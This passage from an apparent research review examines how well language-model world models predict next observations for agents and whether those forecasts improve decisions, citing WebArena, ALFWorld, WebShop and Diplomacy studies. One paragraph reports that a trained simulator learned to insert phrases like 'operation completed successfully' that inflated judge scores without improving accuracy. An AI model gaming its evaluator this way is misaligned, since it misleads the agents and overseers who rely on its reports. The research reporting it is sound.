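Prompted models did badly in an early test of predicting the next page. Chae and colleagues recorded the correct actions for 100 WebArena tasks. They then showed a model a page, the correct action and two possible next pages, and asked which one came next. The wrong option was a page with similar text from the same run. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude scored about the same as guessing. However, the same models chose actions much better when they could read the real next pages.

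That result is now out of date, and it may have been too pessimistic even in 2024. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 100 new samples from WebArena. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was included in both tests, so better models cannot be the main reason its score rose from near chance to 81%. *R-WoM* drew its samples from failed as well as successful runs and left out the steps at the start and end of each run, so the score evidently depends heavily on which pages the test includes.

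Recognizing the right page is also easier than writing it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write the next observation and counted it as correct only if it matched the real one exactly. In ALFWorld, GPT-5 scored 35.1% with instructions alone and 67.1% with three examples in its prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.7% to 77.0%. The examples probably taught the models how ALFWorld phrases its replies, since three examples could hardly teach them how a household works. Exact matching therefore understates what these models can predict, at least when they have no examples.

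Some errors come from losing track of a change that the output never showed, rather than from phrasing. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt, and the terminal prints nothing to show that the file is gone. Many turns later, the agent tries to read the file. The simulator should return an error, but to do so it must have inferred the deletion when it happened and kept track of it.

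Their system, Trace2Env, stores such changes separately from the conversation. It works from recorded runs alone, for cases where the original environment is no longer accessible. A model first compiles these runs into a reference book of typical responses, rules and examples. During simulation, a second model looks up what it needs and proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. A program checks the changes before saving them. The forecasts were better on all five quality scores that Long and colleagues used than when everything was put into one prompt. However, a single forecast may take several lookups.

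### Predicting only what changes

In response to their poor test results, Chae and colleagues trained a world model and changed what it had to predict. A web page in their data takes about 4,000 tokens, even as a simplified outline, and most of it stays the same after a click. A model trained to reproduce whole pages therefore mostly learns to copy unchanged text.

A matching algorithm paired up the elements of each page in the training data with those of the next page, and a program listed the elements that the agent's action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned this list into a short description in ordinary language. If the agent puts a lamp in a shopping cart, for example, the description might be "The cart now contains one item, and a confirmation message has appeared." Llama-3.1-8B then learned to write such descriptions from the task, the current page and the action.

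An ablation on 200 WebArena tasks shows that the form of the forecast matters. The full system solved 44 tasks, but only 29 when the world model predicted whole pages. The agent solved 35 with GPT-4o-mini as an untrained world model and 36 with no forecasts. The gap between 44 and 29 is probably real, but the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The agent did no better with whole-page forecasts than with none, and it may have done worse.

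Among 50 incorrect change-only forecasts, 42% described things that would not be there, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how the page worked, for example predicting that a search would succeed when the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

### Training on recorded transitions

Training has since brought much larger gains. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict observations, using 40,000 recorded runs in each of three text environments, 70,000 in the simulated shop WebShop, and 160,000 single calls to software tools in StableToolBench. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly match the real observation. For prompted models, it shows the best of seven, each given three examples.

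| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The world model behind the near-perfect results in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld received a full description of the initial state, which can include the contents of closed drawers. An agent that writes its own forecasts does not have this information.

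The recorded runs also came from one fairly strong agent, GPT-4o, and forecasts were less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini act inside a world model trained on GPT-4o's runs, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded 0.49 times as often as GPT-4o-mini's direct attempts there. The ratio rose to 0.81 when the world model was trained on runs from four agents. This matters for revision because a simulator is most useful when the draft is bad, and a strong agent's runs contain few bad actions.

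*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a world model of this kind that covers seven domains: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Trained on more than ten million recorded runs, the model first learned to continue the records, then to reason before predicting, and finally to make predictions that scored well with a judge model and, for part of the data, with exact checks.

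To measure fidelity, the Qwen Team compared 2,170 forecasts with real observations. A judge model rated each forecast for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of these ratings, not the percentage of correct forecasts. Training clearly helped, raising the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller version from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, only slightly below the larger version. Search was by far the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, because search results depend on facts that can't be worked out from rules. Factual accuracy was also the lowest of the five ratings.

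In the final stage of training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its forecasts, which raised the judge's ratings without making the forecasts better. Such a phrase would give an agent a reason to keep a bad draft action. The Qwen Team countered these additions with exact checks and stricter instructions for the judge. The team also removed examples from the phone, web and desktop data in which nothing changed after an action, since slow loading had usually caused them. This stops the model from learning to copy the old screen, but it may also have removed examples of actions that really do nothing, like the move to the bin.

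### Looking several steps ahead

Errors accumulate when a simulator builds on its own forecasts. If each forecast is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that k forecasts in a row are all correct is pᵏ. For the trained model in WebShop, with p = 0.79, the chance of ten correct forecasts in a row is about 10%. In ALFWorld, with p = 0.999, it is 99%.

Ni and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses in Diplomacy when it continues from its own predicted boards. They gave a trained Qwen3-8B one player's orders for five rounds. In the fifth round, its F1 score for placing the pieces was 86.5% if it had received the true board before each round, and 55.4% if it had used its own predictions. With all players' orders, the gap was smaller, at 97.9% compared with 94.1%.

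Mei and colleagues found a similar weakness in prompted models. They asked three models for a complete plan for each of 40 website and desktop tasks, and a judge model compared the plans with tutorials. Only 50% to 65% of the plans matched, although the same models had recognized the next page in 77% to 86% of cases. The two results are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 50% with two options and almost nothing with a whole plan. When the models could read relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of their plans matched, so they had mostly lacked knowledge of the particular website or program.

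R-WoM, which Mei and colleagues built on this finding, gives the world model such tutorials before it simulates anything. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 38.5% of 87 desktop tasks, compared with 31.2% for WebDreamer. WebDreamer's results stopped improving or got worse when it simulated more than two steps ahead, while R-WoM's improved up to three steps.

A long forecast can contain errors and still be useful. Li and colleagues had agents make purchases inside the trained model of WebShop, then replayed their actions in the real WebShop. The replays succeeded about two thirds as often as agents that had acted in the real shop from the start. Many of the errors must have been harmless, because the chance of ten perfect forecasts is only 10%, and far fewer replays would have succeeded if every error had caused a failure.

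### Errors that change the decision

Average accuracy counts harmless and harmful errors equally. Suppose one draft in twenty has no effect. A simulator that gets every successful action right but also predicts success for the useless ones is 95% accurate, yet it never flags a useless draft. WorldEvolver made this kind of error in its forecast for the soap bottle.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much the location of errors matters. Their environment is a small grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for the task, including the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The other six do not, such as a colour and the positions of two wandering objects. Wang and colleagues took the exact rules and added random noise to the predictions, sometimes to the numbers that matter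 and sometimes to the others. They measured what they call decision-relevant prediction error:

error = average over H steps of Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is the true value of the j-th number, ŝⱼ is its predicted value, and H is 10. The weight wⱼ is zero for numbers that do not affect the decision. If all twelve numbers have equal weights, the formula gives the ordinary total error.

Across 55 world models, decision-relevant error tracked the planner's success rate much more closely than total error did. The rank correlations with success were −0.84 for decision-relevant error and −0.25 for total error, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. Among the 48 models with artificial noise, they were −0.98 and −0.32. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the planner reached the goal in 97% of attempts with the first and 37% with the second.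 All of the noise added to the first model was in numbers that did not matter to the planner's decisions.

Which numbers matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues made a second version of the task in which the colour determined which of two goals was safe. A model with noise in the colour had done as well as any in the original task, but its success rate fell from 97% to 82% in the second version.

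A model's accuracy on one rare event can matter more than its accuracy on everything else. One model learned from random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but after a pickup it predicted 0.19 for holding the key, and the simulated door opened only at 0.5 or more. Every simulated path through the wall therefore failed, and the planner never reached the goal.

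Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure reliably predicted which would succeed more often. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded in only 4% of attempts, because its simulated states drifted away from anything in its training data. The planner could not read the six irrelevant numbers, so errors in them could not affect its plans. But a language model reads the whole forecast, and an irrelevant error such as an invented object on a shelf might well distract it.

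The Diplomacy results also show how averages can mislead. Given only one player's orders, the trained Qwen3-1.7B predicted where the pieces would be on the next board with an F1 score of 84.1%, while copying the current board scores 81.5%. The model got the whole board right in 20.1% of cases, but in only 1.6% of movement rounds, in which the players' orders interact most.

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) studied a planner that uses forecasts to veto actions. It simulates six actions, rejects any whose predicted outcome becomes unsafe within three steps, and does nothing if none are left. The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence each other, and did not involve language models. Madapathi scaled the safety scores so that a planner with the true rules gets 0 and one that assumes nothing will change gets 1. A world model that learned the causal links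 between variables scored 0.25 with 10 variables and 0.41 with 20, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 for the best of the other models.

Here too, lower prediction error did not reliably mean greater safety. The best model predicted more accurately than the others in all 396 paired comparisons, but with 10 variables it was safer than the best of them in only 8 of 15 pairs. With 20 variables, two of the other models had errors of 0.037 and 0.078 but almost the same safety scores, 0.57 and 0.59. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, but Madapathi withdrew this claim because the model had learned no connections between variables and the task tested only whether a model could handle values outside its training range.

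### Why the winning candidate looks too good

Comparing several candidates adds a further problem. The score of an action is its true value plus some error:

score = true value + error

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action favours both actions with a high true value and actions whose scores are much too high. The more actions it compares, the more likely it is that at least one of them has such an error.

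Suppose the agent at the bin considers taking the CD, which is worth 60 points, and several useless moves, each worth 40. The simulator always scores taking the CD correctly. For each useless move, there is an independent 10% chance that it wrongly predicts success and scores the move 70; otherwise it scores the move correctly. With n candidates, including taking the CD, the chance that at least one useless move scores higher than taking the CD is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

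| Candidates | Chance that a useless move wins | Average predicted value of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| 4 | 27% | 62.7 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 52% | 65.2 | 49.6 |
| 16 | 79% | 67.9 | 44.1 |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row, but the predicted value rises while the true value falls. The example is unfavorable to longer lists because the best action is among the candidates from the start. In practice, a longer list may add a better action, which narrows the coverage gap described earlier, so the true value can rise at first.

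Ni and colleagues observed this effect in Diplomacy. In each movement round, their agent received up to 32 candidate sets of orders from a program that imitates human players. A trained Qwen3-1.7B predicted the board after each set, and the agent chose the set with the most predicted supply centres, the territories that players compete for. With more candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen set grew, but the gain in the real game did not. The model made these predictions without the other players' orders. When it received all players' orders, choosing among ten candidates worked almost as well with the model as with the rules engine.

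Predictions for whole plans were even less accurate. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten rounds inside a version of the model trained on less data, again without the other players' orders. The agent kept at least its initial number of supply centres in 82.8% of these simulated games, but in only 41.2% when they replayed its orders in the engine. The same agent managed 65.0% when it played directly in the engine without a world model.

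To compare two actions, an agent needs a simulator that correctly predicts the difference between their outcomes. Ni and colleagues tested this by replacing a player's orders and having the model predict the board for both the original and the new orders. When the replacement made no difference to the true board, the trained Qwen3-8B still predicted different boards in 59.6% of cases, and in 29.4% when it was given every player's orders. An agent that relies on such forecasts will often prefer one action to another when both lead to the same board.

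Repeated checks of a single decision may have the same problem. Li and colleagues let agents in WebShop ask the trained world model whether a purchase would complete the task. If the forecast was negative, the agent went on shopping and could ask again later. With up to two checks, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, the rates were only 25.6% and 51.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the context and the agent's behavior, which makes the forecasts less reliable. Another likely reason is that each additional check gives a wrong purchase another chance to pass. GPT-4o, however, did best with the limit of 50, rising from 29.4% to 36.7%.

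## True outcomes and the model's own predictions compared

An experimenter can remove prediction errors by executing every candidate action in a copy of the environment and showing the model the true next states. If the model still chooses badly, it either misreads the outcomes or cannot act on them. If it chooses well with the true next states but badly with its own predictions, errors in those predictions are causing the bad choices.

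### Choosing with the true outcomes in view

Chae and colleagues gave four models 100 decisions from WebArena. Each decision came with ten actions: one that a person had marked as correct, and nine that GPT-4o-mini had written as wrong alternatives. When the models saw only the current page, they picked the correct action in 49% of cases on average. GPT-4o scored 53% this way, and 73% when it could also read the page to which each action would lead. (The paper speaks of gains of "up to 38%". This is a relative figure, since 20 points is 38% of 53.)

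GPT-4o could evidently use outcomes, but it still missed 27 of the 100 correct actions when shown every outcome. Some of these misses may be due to flaws in the test, since websites often offer several ways to do the same thing and some of the "wrong" actions GPT-4o-mini wrote may have worked. But an agent's own mistakes are probably harder to reject than actions that another model wrote to be wrong.

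WorldEvolver ran a similar check before adding its confidence filter. At points in recorded runs, an agent based on Gemma-4-26B-A4B chose an action with no forecast, a faulty forecast or a perfect one. Its choices matched the recorded actions more often with perfect forecasts than with none, and less often with faulty ones. An equally good action counted as wrong if it differed from the recorded one. The perfect forecasts may also have given away the recorded action. If they were the next observations in the recorded runs, a line such as "You pick up the cd 1 from the garbagecan 1." would have revealed it.

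Models' own predictions of the next state contain much less than this. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how much of the true next observation a prediction captured. GPT-4o's own predictions covered 34% of the observation's sentences, and those of the small model trained for the purpose covered 43%. This is consistent with the ablation described earlier, in which predictions from an untrained GPT-4o-mini did not improve the agent's success rate.

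However, that ablation cannot show why the predictions failed. Removing the predictions takes away both their content and a sentence or two of text about each action, and either change could affect the agent's choice. Separating the two effects requires notes that look like predictions but contain different information.

### Changing only the note

Chen and Chen ran this experiment in ALFWorld with a planner that resembles Gu and colleagues' WebDreamer. For each candidate action, a model reads the task, the first observation, up to ten recent steps, the action and a short note about it. Only the note differs between conditions. The model then rates the action from 1 (useless) to 9 (clearly the best next step), and the planner picks the highest-rated one.

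The score is an average over all nine ratings, weighted by the probability P(r) that the model gives to each:

score = Σ r × P(r)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the score is 7.4. This avoids the ties that WebDreamer's three-value scale can produce.

Chen and Chen let an optimal planner play 267 games twice and replaced about a quarter of its actions with random ones, so that some decisions would come after a mistake. They sampled 1,590 decisions from these games. Each decision has four candidate actions: the planner's action, two others that would work, and one that worked elsewhere in the game but has no effect now, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent has left.

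The planner also graded every candidate by the number of steps it would take to finish the task:

cost(a) = 1 + length of the shortest plan after action a

In the CD example, an agent that takes the CD still has to go to the lamp and switch it on, so finishing the task this way takes 3 steps. Going to garbagecan 1 again changes nothing and leaves three steps to do, for a total of 4. A choice is correct if no other candidate leads to a lower total. Only one candidate is correct in 96% of decisions, and guessing would be right about 26% of the time. Accuracy treats all wrong choices alike, although an impossible action wastes one step and a possible but wrong action wastes 1.51 steps on average.

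The three models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B (with its reasoning mode switched off) and Gemma-4-31B. In the main conditions, the model that scored the actions also wrote any predictions. For the useless move to garbagecan 1, the scoring model could find one of these notes:

- The true next state is "Nothing happens."
- The self-written prediction describes an arrival at the bin that reveals the CD.
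- The flipped outcome turns failures into successes and successes into failures, so here it also describes an arrival.
- A shuffled note belongs to another candidate, for example "You pick up the cd 1 from the garbagecan 1."
- The statement of purpose explains what the move is meant to achieve, without predicting its result.
- The filler is a neutral sentence about candidate actions in general, cut to the length of the self-written prediction.

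Another kind of note gives the true next state but leaves out the list of objects that come into view. The table shows decision accuracy without notes, in percent, and how much each kind of note changed it, in percentage points.

| Note | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Filler | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-written prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
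| Self-written prediction, shuffled | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True next state | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True next state, objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True next state, shuffled | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True next state, flipped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

True next states helped all three models, while their own predictions made no measurable difference. The models did not ignore the content of the notes, because false notes, whether shuffled or flipped, lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Length had little effect, since filler changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

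The result held for Llama and Qwen when the model saw all four candidates with their notes side by side and named the best one, but Gemma behaved differently. It scored 63.6% without notes, 69.2% with its own predictions and 70.3% with filler. Without the filler condition, the predictions would have appeared to cause a gain of almost six points that filler also produced. Statements of purpose helped Gemma most (79.2%), more than true next states (74.5%), so it seems to have trouble comparing bare commands in a list.

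In all these tests, the program attached the notes, so the model could not choose whether to get a forecast. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents given the choice often avoid calling a simulator.

### The CD example in numbers

In the decision at the bin, Llama without notes scored taking the CD at 7.34 and going to garbagecan 1 at 6.82, so it would have correctly taken the CD. Adding Llama's own prediction of the move's outcome raised the move's score to 7.47, which put it first. With the true next state, the move's score fell to 5.04.

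| Note on "go to garbagecan 1" | Score of the move |
|---|---|
| None | 6.82 |
| Self-written prediction (arrival, CD in view) | 7.47 |
| True next state ("Nothing happens.") | 5.04 |

The prediction describes what the agent is looking for. It is correct that the CD is in the bin but wrong about the effect of the command. Llama had the information to avoid this error, because the record showed that the agent was at the bin, and the prediction prompt included the rule that an impossible action returns "Nothing happens."

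Even the true next state lowered the score only to 5.04, near the middle of the scale, although a command with no effect deserves a 1. This was enough here because a good alternative scored above 7, but 5.04 might have won against three mediocre alternatives. Across all decisions, Llama, the small model, still picked the impossible action 10.3% of the time when it could read that nothing would happen, about half the 20.7% without notes. Qwen and Gemma did so in only 0.7% of decisions.

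### Executability

Chen and Chen compared every prediction the models wrote with the true next state, checking whether the action takes effect and which objects come into view. All three models were poor at naming the objects, with F1 scores between 0.16 and 0.18. They differed far more in predicting whether an action would work. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, Gemma for 27% and Qwen for 25%.

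The errors depended on the kind of action. The table gives the percentage of impossible actions that each model predicted would succeed, for the four most common kinds of action.

| Impossible action | Number | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an object that is not at hand | 658 | 77 | 18 | 6 |
| Put down an object the agent is not holding | 417 | 95 | 31 | 32 |
| Go to the place where the agent already is | 209 | 100 | 22 | 98 |
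| Open or close something elsewhere | 190 | 86 | 40 | 16 |

Gemma's false-success rate for repeated moves was unusually high, at 98%, mostly because it had not been told that ALFWorld rejects a command to go where the agent already is. A person might make the same mistake, since going to the counter where one is already standing is not a failure in a real kitchen. When Chen and Chen added this rule and several others to the prompt and asked the models to check such preconditions before predicting, Gemma's overall rate of false successes fell from 27% to 3%.

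Whether a prediction helped also depended mainly on whether it got executability right. In a regression that controlled for whether the model was already right without notes, each additional candidate whose executability was predicted correctly was associated with more than three times the odds of a correct choice for Llama and Qwen, and almost six times for Gemma. Naming the right objects mattered slightly for Llama and not measurably for the others. When Llama got executability right for all four candidates, its predictions raised accuracy by 10.7 points. But this can have happened in at most 14% of decisions, because each decision contains an impossible action and Llama recognized only 14% of these actions.

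Llama's scores without notes did not distinguish possible actions from impossible ones at all, and its predictions hardly did better. The predictions repeated the mistakes in its scores, which explains why Llama did not improve.

Qwen and Gemma recognized about three quarters of the impossible actions but gained nothing, because they rarely chose such actions anyway. Without notes, Qwen picked the impossible action in 3.7% of decisions and Gemma in 2.6%, so even perfect warnings could have corrected only those few choices. Warnings were also more common where they were less needed. Qwen predicted the failure in 84% of cases when it had already ranked the impossible action last, but in only 62% of other cases. Gemma's figures were 80% and 62%.

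This pattern is a problem for an agent that revises a single draft. The draft is the action the model prefers, so if it is impossible, the model has already overlooked its failure once. The 62% includes impossible actions that the model ranked second or third, and the rate could well be lower for those it ranked first.

### Repaired and borrowed predictions

A regression cannot show that predicting executability better would cause better choices, since decisions with easily predicted outcomes may also be easy to make. Chen and Chen therefore corrected the model's own predictions, but only where they were wrong about executability. They replaced each false prediction of success with "Nothing happens." and each false prediction of failure with the true next state, with its objects hidden.

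This repair raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama, 2.1 for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma. The larger models gained nearly as much as they did from the true next state with hidden objects, and Llama gained about three quarters as much. The repair left the other prediction errors in place, including the invented objects, so those errors had done little harm.

The models could not make the repair themselves. The precondition check reduced false successes to 32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma, but accuracy changed by only −0.4, +1.3 and −0.2 points. The check introduced a new error in Llama, which now predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. Gemma's result is harder to explain because its false successes had almost disappeared. False alarms may have contributed there too, since the repair with true outcomes removed them and the check did not.

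Gemma's result with a shorter note supports the same conclusion. When the note contained only a verdict on whether the action would work, Gemma picked the impossible action in just 0.5% of decisions, but its accuracy fell by 2.3 points because it made more mistakes of another kind.

If self-written predictions fail because they contain only information the model already has, predictions from a model with more knowledge should help. Chen and Chen gave each model another model's predictions for the same candidates. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, almost as much as the repair, and cut its rate of impossible choices from 20.7% to 12.5%. Gemma, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen, lost 1.0 point with Qwen's predictions. Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5.

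This is the strongest evidence in the experiment because Llama received the same kind of notes in the same prompt, and only the source of the notes changed. Llama could use a prediction well enough when it contained information Llama lacked. The result is also evidence against using a small model to predict outcomes for a larger one, at least without training the small model first.

Chen and Chen also tried predictions that describe what an action changes instead of giving the exact observation. These raised Llama's score by 2.7 points but lowered the larger models' scores by about 3 points each. On websites, such descriptions had worked better than predictions of whole pages. But an ALFWorld observation is only a sentence or two, so a description saves no space and may leave out a detail that matters.

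### Objects that nobody could have predicted

True next states help more than predicted ones partly because they contain information that no model could predict. When the agent opens a closed drawer, for example, the true next state lists what is inside, which a model could not work out even from a perfect understanding of how drawers work.

When the newly visible objects were hidden, Llama kept 7.2 points of its 11.0-point gain, because it mainly needed to learn which actions work. The larger models kept much less, with Qwen keeping 2.6 of 8.4 points and Gemma 2.5 of 8.1, so more than two thirds of their gain came from seeing the new objects.

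The grading adds to this effect. The optimal planner knows where every object is, so it may mark drawer 3 as the only correct choice even when the agent has no reason to prefer it to drawer 2. In 572 of the 1,590 decisions, the correct action was to visit or open a place the agent had not yet come across. True next states raised accuracy in these decisions by 20.3 points for Llama, 21.3 for Qwen and 18.1 for Gemma. The models' own predictions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

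The remaining 1,018 decisions are a fairer test, because the agent's earlier observations determine the correct action. The overall gains and the gains in the other group imply that true next states added only about 6 points here for Llama, 1 for Qwen and 2.5 for Gemma. About nine tenths of Qwen's overall gain came from decisions that required it to look somewhere new. The gap of 8 to 11 points between true and self-written outcomes therefore does not measure how badly these models understand a household.

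A better world model, such as a predictor trained on ALFWorld, could therefore help Llama identify which commands work. It could give Qwen and Gemma little more than better guesses about where household objects such as soap are usually kept, unless it could also receive a description of the hidden objects, like the near-perfect world model that Li and colleagues trained.

### Why the same predictions help over a whole task

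Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play all 134 unseen games, with up to 40 steps per game. They left Llama out because it solved only 9 of 274 games in a trial run with a limit of 16 steps per game. At each step, the model sampled eight actions, and the planner scored up to four distinct ones. The table gives the number of games solved and, in brackets, the average number of steps. In the first row, the agent executed the model's most likely action without scoring.

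| Note | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 100 (17.4) | 104 (17.3) |
| Scoring without notes | 109 (17.3) | 95 (19.2) |
| Purpose | 116 (15.8) | 99 (18.4) |
| Recalled observation | 117 (14.7) | 97 (18.5) |
| Self-written prediction | 121 (13.7) | 103 (18.0) |
| Self-written prediction, shuffled | 102 (20.8) | not run |
| True next state | 119 (12.7) | 104 (17.3) |

The models' own predictions had made no difference to single decisions, but here they raised Qwen's success rate by 9.0 points, from 81.3% to 90.3% (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.2). Gemma's rose by 6.0 points, from 70.9% to 76.9% (0.7 to 11.2). Predictions that were mostly wrong about what the agent would find did as well as true next states.

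Chen and Chen's explanation is that a prediction puts what the agent already knows next to the action it concerns. A command such as "go to shelf 4" does not show that shelf 4 was empty, so the model has to find this in the record while it is scoring, and it may miss it. When it has to predict the result, it looks up shelf 4 and writes down that the shelf is empty.

The recalled observation tests this directly, since it contains no prediction. If the agent has been to a place before, the note repeats what it last saw there. Otherwise, the note states that the agent has not been there. Adding these notes raised Qwen's total from 109 games to 117, two thirds of the gain from self-written predictions. It also reduced returns to places already visited from 39% of moves to 29%, compared with 32% for predictions. The program can assemble the notes from the record without calling the model, while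 predictions take an extra call for every candidate.

The other third of the gain may come from guesses about where things are. In 24% of its predictions for places it had not visited, Qwen imagined that the object it was looking for would be there. When it followed one of these predictions, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes. A hint that doubles the chance of finding something is a useful prediction, even if it is usually wrong. Chen and Chen therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that the gain does not come from predicting the world, on the grounds that two thirds of the imagined objects were missing. But Qwen did not often follow such hints, so the share of all first visits that revealed the object rose only from 16% to 19%.

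In one game, the agent had to find a watch and put it on a safe. Without notes, Qwen visited shelves 1 to 12 in order, opened two cabinets and the safe, and then went through all twelve shelves again, without success. With its own predictions, it predicted a watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. It found none on the armchair, searched several other places and found a watch in a drawer, finishing in 16 steps. There was a watch on the dresser, but the agent never went there. The predictions helped by directing the search to likely places, even though the one it followed was false.

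This game also points to a simpler cause of failure, which is that the model could no longer read its earlier observations. The prompts showed at most the last ten steps. By the time Qwen returned to shelf 1, its first visit was at least fifteen steps back, and the same was true of each following shelf. If the program that wrote the recalled observations searched the whole game, some of those notes gave the model information it lacked. A longer prompt might have achieved part of the gain without any notes.

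### Reconciling the two results

The single decisions came from games that the optimal planner had played, apart from the random moves. The planner does not search the same shelves twice, so these games contain few situations in which an agent forgets where it has been. Half of the decisions also came from the first three steps, when there is little to look up. Recalled observations did not help in this setting either, and they lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.4 points. Agents that play for themselves search longer and repeat themselves more, so reminders are more useful to them.

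The two measures also differ in how they score a sensible guess that turns out wrong. An agent that checks the likeliest drawer gets no credit in a single decision if the object is in another one, but over a whole game this approach finds the object sooner on average. True next states were still better than predictions by this standard. With them, 25% of Qwen's first visits revealed the object, and its games were a step shorter on average. Qwen solved no more games with them than with predictions, probably because 40 steps leave time to recover from an unlucky search. The true next states also covered only the candidates Qwen proposed, so they could not help when all of these were bad.

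Qwen solved 19 fewer games (14.2 points) when the predictions were shuffled than when each was paired with its own action, which confirms that a prediction must belong to its action. Part of this difference is harm from misleading predictions, since Qwen also did worse with shuffled predictions than with none. The 12-game difference between correctly paired predictions and no predictions is therefore the better measure of what the predictions contributed. These games had no filler condition, so the effect of having any text at all was not tested, although filler made no difference when the same models scored single actions.

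Gemma's gain looks weaker when compared with an agent that does no scoring. Gemma solved 104 games by executing its most likely action, but only 95 when it scored bare commands. Adding its own predictions to the scoring raised this to 103, and adding true next states raised it to 104. These additions roughly offset the loss from scoring, so Gemma did no better than the plain agent despite the extra calls. Qwen did gain from the whole procedure, solving 121 games compared with 100 without it.

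Qwen's score with its own predictions was only two games higher than with true next states and four higher than with recalled observations. Each condition ran with a single random seed, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of games but not for variation between runs. The two-thirds figure for recalled observations (8 games out of 12) is therefore rough. The finding that Qwen did better with its own predictions than without notes is much more secure.

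### Beyond one household

Every decision in the experiment contained exactly one impossible action. Chen and Chen chose this design because agents often propose such actions, but it fixes their share at one in four, regardless of how common they are in practice. If impossible actions were rarer, Llama would choose them less often, and the repaired or borrowed predictions would have fewer mistakes to correct. The regression would probably change too, since executability can hardly affect a choice among four actions that can all be executed. The lack of gain for Qwen and Gemma depends less on the design, because they avoided almost all the impossible actions anyway.

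ALFWorld is also unusually regular. The same command in the same state always has the same result, and most results fit into one sentence. On a website, most clicks do something, and the hard part is knowing what. Predictions could help more there if the model knows how such sites usually work but does not use that knowledge when it reads a bare list of buttons. They could also do more harm, because the agent may act on an invented button or product. The experiment also did not include models that reason at length before scoring an action. These models may already use the relevant part of the record when they reason, which would leave even less for a written prediction to add.

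The web ablation by Chae and colleagues agrees with the household results. GPT-4o-mini both proposed the actions and predicted their outcomes, and its predictions did not help. The agent did best with predictions from a small model trained on about 14,000 recorded steps showing what happens on these sites after a click.

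## Whether models consult a simulator and use it well

In the experiments above, a program gave the model the outcomes automatically. Many agents instead have a simulator as a tool they can choose to call. Chen and Chen raised decision accuracy by 8 to 11 points by putting true next states in the prompt, but an agent that has to request those states benefits only if it calls the simulator at the right moment and for the right action.

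Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in this situation in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026).

### Nine models in three modes

The models take both images and text as input. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares. In Navigation, it looks for an object in a simulated home and approaches it. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves blocks with a robot arm. The simulator for these four tasks was an exact copy of the environment. The model sent it a short sequence of actions and received up to three images of the outcome, always including the final state.

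The models also answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about space and movement in pictures. The scene in a photograph can't be copied, so the simulator here was Wan2.1, which generates a video of the change a model describes.

Each model worked in three modes. In the first, the prompt did not mention a simulator. In the second, the prompt included instructions for calling one, and the model could choose whether to use it. In the third, the prompt included an instruction to simulate the plan before every real action. The table gives percentage success rates on the four agent tasks. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the model called the optional simulator at least once.

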